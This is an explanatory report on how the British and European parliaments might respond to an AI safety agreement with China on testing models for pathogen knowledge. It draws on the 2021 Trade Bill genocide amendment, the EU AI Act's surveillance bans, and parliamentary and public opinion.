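The Commons has never used its power to delay a treaty, according to *Treaty scrutiny* (2025) by Lord Goldsmith, a former attorney general who chaired the Lords committee that examines treaties at the time. The Lords has voted against a treaty once, in January 2024, over the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, but the government ratified it three months later. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), Goldsmith called the Commons power "more theoretical than real",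 because governments tend to refuse time for the debate it requires. Lord Hannay, another member of the committee, complained that ministers often avoid scrutiny altogether by choosing a memorandum of understanding over a treaty.

A British government with a Commons majority could therefore join an AI agreement with China despite strong objections. Critics would have more influence if the agreement required a new law, for example to let inspectors into computing centres, because Parliament can amend a bill and ministers who need it have to find time for it. Critics of trade with China used a bill in this way in 2020 and 2021.

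### The genocide amendment

After leaving the EU, Britain needed a Trade Bill to run its own trade policy. Lord Alton, an independent peer, and the Conservative MP Nusrat Ghani led a campaign, chiefly with the Uyghurs in mind, to use the bill against trade deals with states that commit genocide. International courts could not easily hear the Uyghurs' case, so the campaigners wanted British judges to hear it.

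The first version would have revoked a bilateral trade agreement if the High Court found that the other country had committed genocide. Members of the persecuted group could have applied to the court themselves. The government objected that courts should not control trade policy, and each later version gave judges less power.

| Version | Who would examine the evidence | What would follow | Votes in 2021 |
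|---|---|---|---|
| First | High Court | The trade agreement ends | Commons rejects it, 319–308, 19 January |
| Second | High Court, or the equivalent in Scotland or Northern Ireland | Parliament debates the finding | Lords backs it, 359–188, 2 February; Commons replaces it, 318–302, 9 February |
| Third | Five members of Parliament who had been senior judges | Ministers respond, and the Commons can debate and vote | Lords backs it, 367–214, 23 February; Commons refuses it, 318–300, 22 March |
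| Final compromise | A Commons committee, which looks only for credible reports of genocide | Ministers respond, and the committee can obtain a debate on a motion it has drafted | Commons insists on it, 318–297, 22 March |

The Commons figures come from *House of Commons* (2021) by TheyWorkForYou, which tracks MPs' votes, and the Lords figures from UK Parliament's *Trade Bill* (2021). In January, 34 Conservatives voted against their government, which had a majority of about 80, according to City AM's *Tory rebellion to stop UK trade deals with ‘genocidal’ regimes fall short*. If six more MPs had switched sides, the government would have lost.

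The compromise became section 3 of the *Trade Act 2021*. The section applies to countries negotiating a free trade agreement with Britain. China was not one of them, so the section did not cover the case that had prompted it. Tim Loughton, one of the Conservative rebels, said in the final debate that it would give the Uyghurs no protection. Luke de Pulford, who started the campaign, agreed that the law did "little to address the worst culprits", in the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China's *UK Government narrowly avoids defeat on ‘genocide amendment’, makes major concessions*.

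The campaign had more effect outside the bill. On the day of the last vote, Britain sanctioned Chinese officials over Xinjiang for the first time, in coordination with the EU. Ghani, in *The Trade Bill and the Alton/Ghani Genocide Amendment*, credited pressure from campaigners. The timing also suited ministers. In the debate, the trade minister Greg Hands cited the sanctions as proof that the government was acting and asked wavering MPs to support the government.

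None of the four versions would have covered an agreement on AI-made pathogens, because all were limited to trade agreements. They also required evidence of genocide, a much higher threshold than intrusive surveillance.

### From trade deals to a safety agreement

The main moral argument for the amendment was about profit. Emily Thornberry, Labour's trade spokeswoman, argued that some crimes were too great to ignore "on the basis of commercial self-interest". Drew Hendry of the Scottish National Party did not want British trade to prop up the economy of a state committing genocide, according to Hansard's *Consideration of Lords message* (2021). The forced labour complaint against the EU's investment agreement was similar, since European companies might have earned money from factories that used Uyghur workers.

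An agreement to test AI models for knowledge of pathogens would not enrich European companies or finance Chinese police. Thornberry could have opposed every trade deal with Beijing and supported such an agreement without contradicting herself. The remaining objection is that signing gives Beijing respectability, and British and European legislators have seldom relied on that objection alone.

But without commercial gains, a safety agreement would also have fewer supporters. European manufacturers wanted the investment agreement for the market access it would bring, and it failed anyway. A safety agreement would have to rely on support from researchers, officials and worried voters. Legislators would also face little immediate backlash for rejecting it, because nobody loses an existing job or export order when an agreement on future pathogens fails.

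The closest match to an agreement with modest aims may be an obscure European Parliament vote of November 2020. MEPs voted 645 to 22, with 18 abstentions, to approve an agreement with China that protects the names of regional foods and drinks, such as feta. This was also a commercial agreement, and it did nothing for human rights. MEPs expressed concern about the Uyghurs in a separate resolution, so they were evidently willing to approve a narrow text with Beijing and make their complaint elsewhere, only weeks before the row over the investment agreement began. The food agreement was dull and involved no summit, which probably helped. An AI agreement would attract far more attention, but its supporters could also put human rights concerns in a separate resolution.

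The European Parliament can only accept or reject an agreement as a whole, so it cannot attach terms as the US Senate can. But it can bargain before the vote, because the Commission must keep it informed throughout the negotiations and knows it might reject the agreement. MEPs could ask the Commission to promise regular reports on AI surveillance in China, or ask the EU to declare that the agreement does not endorse such surveillance. The EU attached two declarations when it joined the AI convention, but they concerned the convention's scope, not another government's conduct.

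### The EU's ban on some AI surveillance

Europeans would find silence more awkward than Americans would, because the EU has outlawed some of the practices at issue. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned, among other things:

- collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or political opinions, with an exception for some police work;
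- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated harm;
- live face recognition by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

Chinese police have used systems that pick out Uyghurs by their appearance, and people flagged by the Xinjiang policing platform have faced detention despite committing no crime. An MEP could reasonably ask why the EU considers such practices intolerable within its own borders but ignores them when signing an AI agreement with the government that uses them most. The question would embarrass the Commission more than the same question about forced labour did, because the agreement would be about AI.

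The Commission would have a fair legal answer, because the AI Act covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU and does not regulate Chinese police. An agreement with China on pathogens would leave all of the act's bans in force. Beijing would also describe much of its surveillance as national security, which the act exempts. When the EU joined the AI convention, the Council told the Commission not to discuss national security uses of AI at the convention's meetings.

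European governments could also be criticized because the EU's AI Act does not stop European companies from exporting systems that they may not sell at home. MEPs who want to limit repression in China could close that gap whether or not the agreement is approved, which would make the agreement's omission of surveillance easier to defend.

### Opinion in the two parliaments and among the public

International limits on AI have support at Westminster. In December 2025 more than 100 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. One of them, the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne, compared the danger of superintelligent AI with that of nuclear war and argued that only international cooperation could prevent a reckless race. The campaign was not about China, and its supporters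 might disagree over an agreement with Beijing.

Contacts with Beijing have also resumed. Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited in January 2026. In May, a delegation of MEPs held its first meeting with Chinese legislators in China since Beijing lifted its restrictions on the European Parliament. EEAS's *Press Statement* (2026) reports that the Europeans raised human rights alongside trade and global issues. The European Parliament's foreign affairs committee visited in July. These visits suggest that many MEPs now accept talks with Beijing provided they can raise human rights, but they do not show how those MEPs would vote on a treaty.

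Ordinary Europeans might be hard to convince, mainly because they doubt Beijing's competence or good faith. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Pew did not ask about treaties or surveillance, and people who distrust Chinese regulation may want an agreement with inspections even more. Given these figures, a legislator's safer argument against an agreement would be that China will not keep it.
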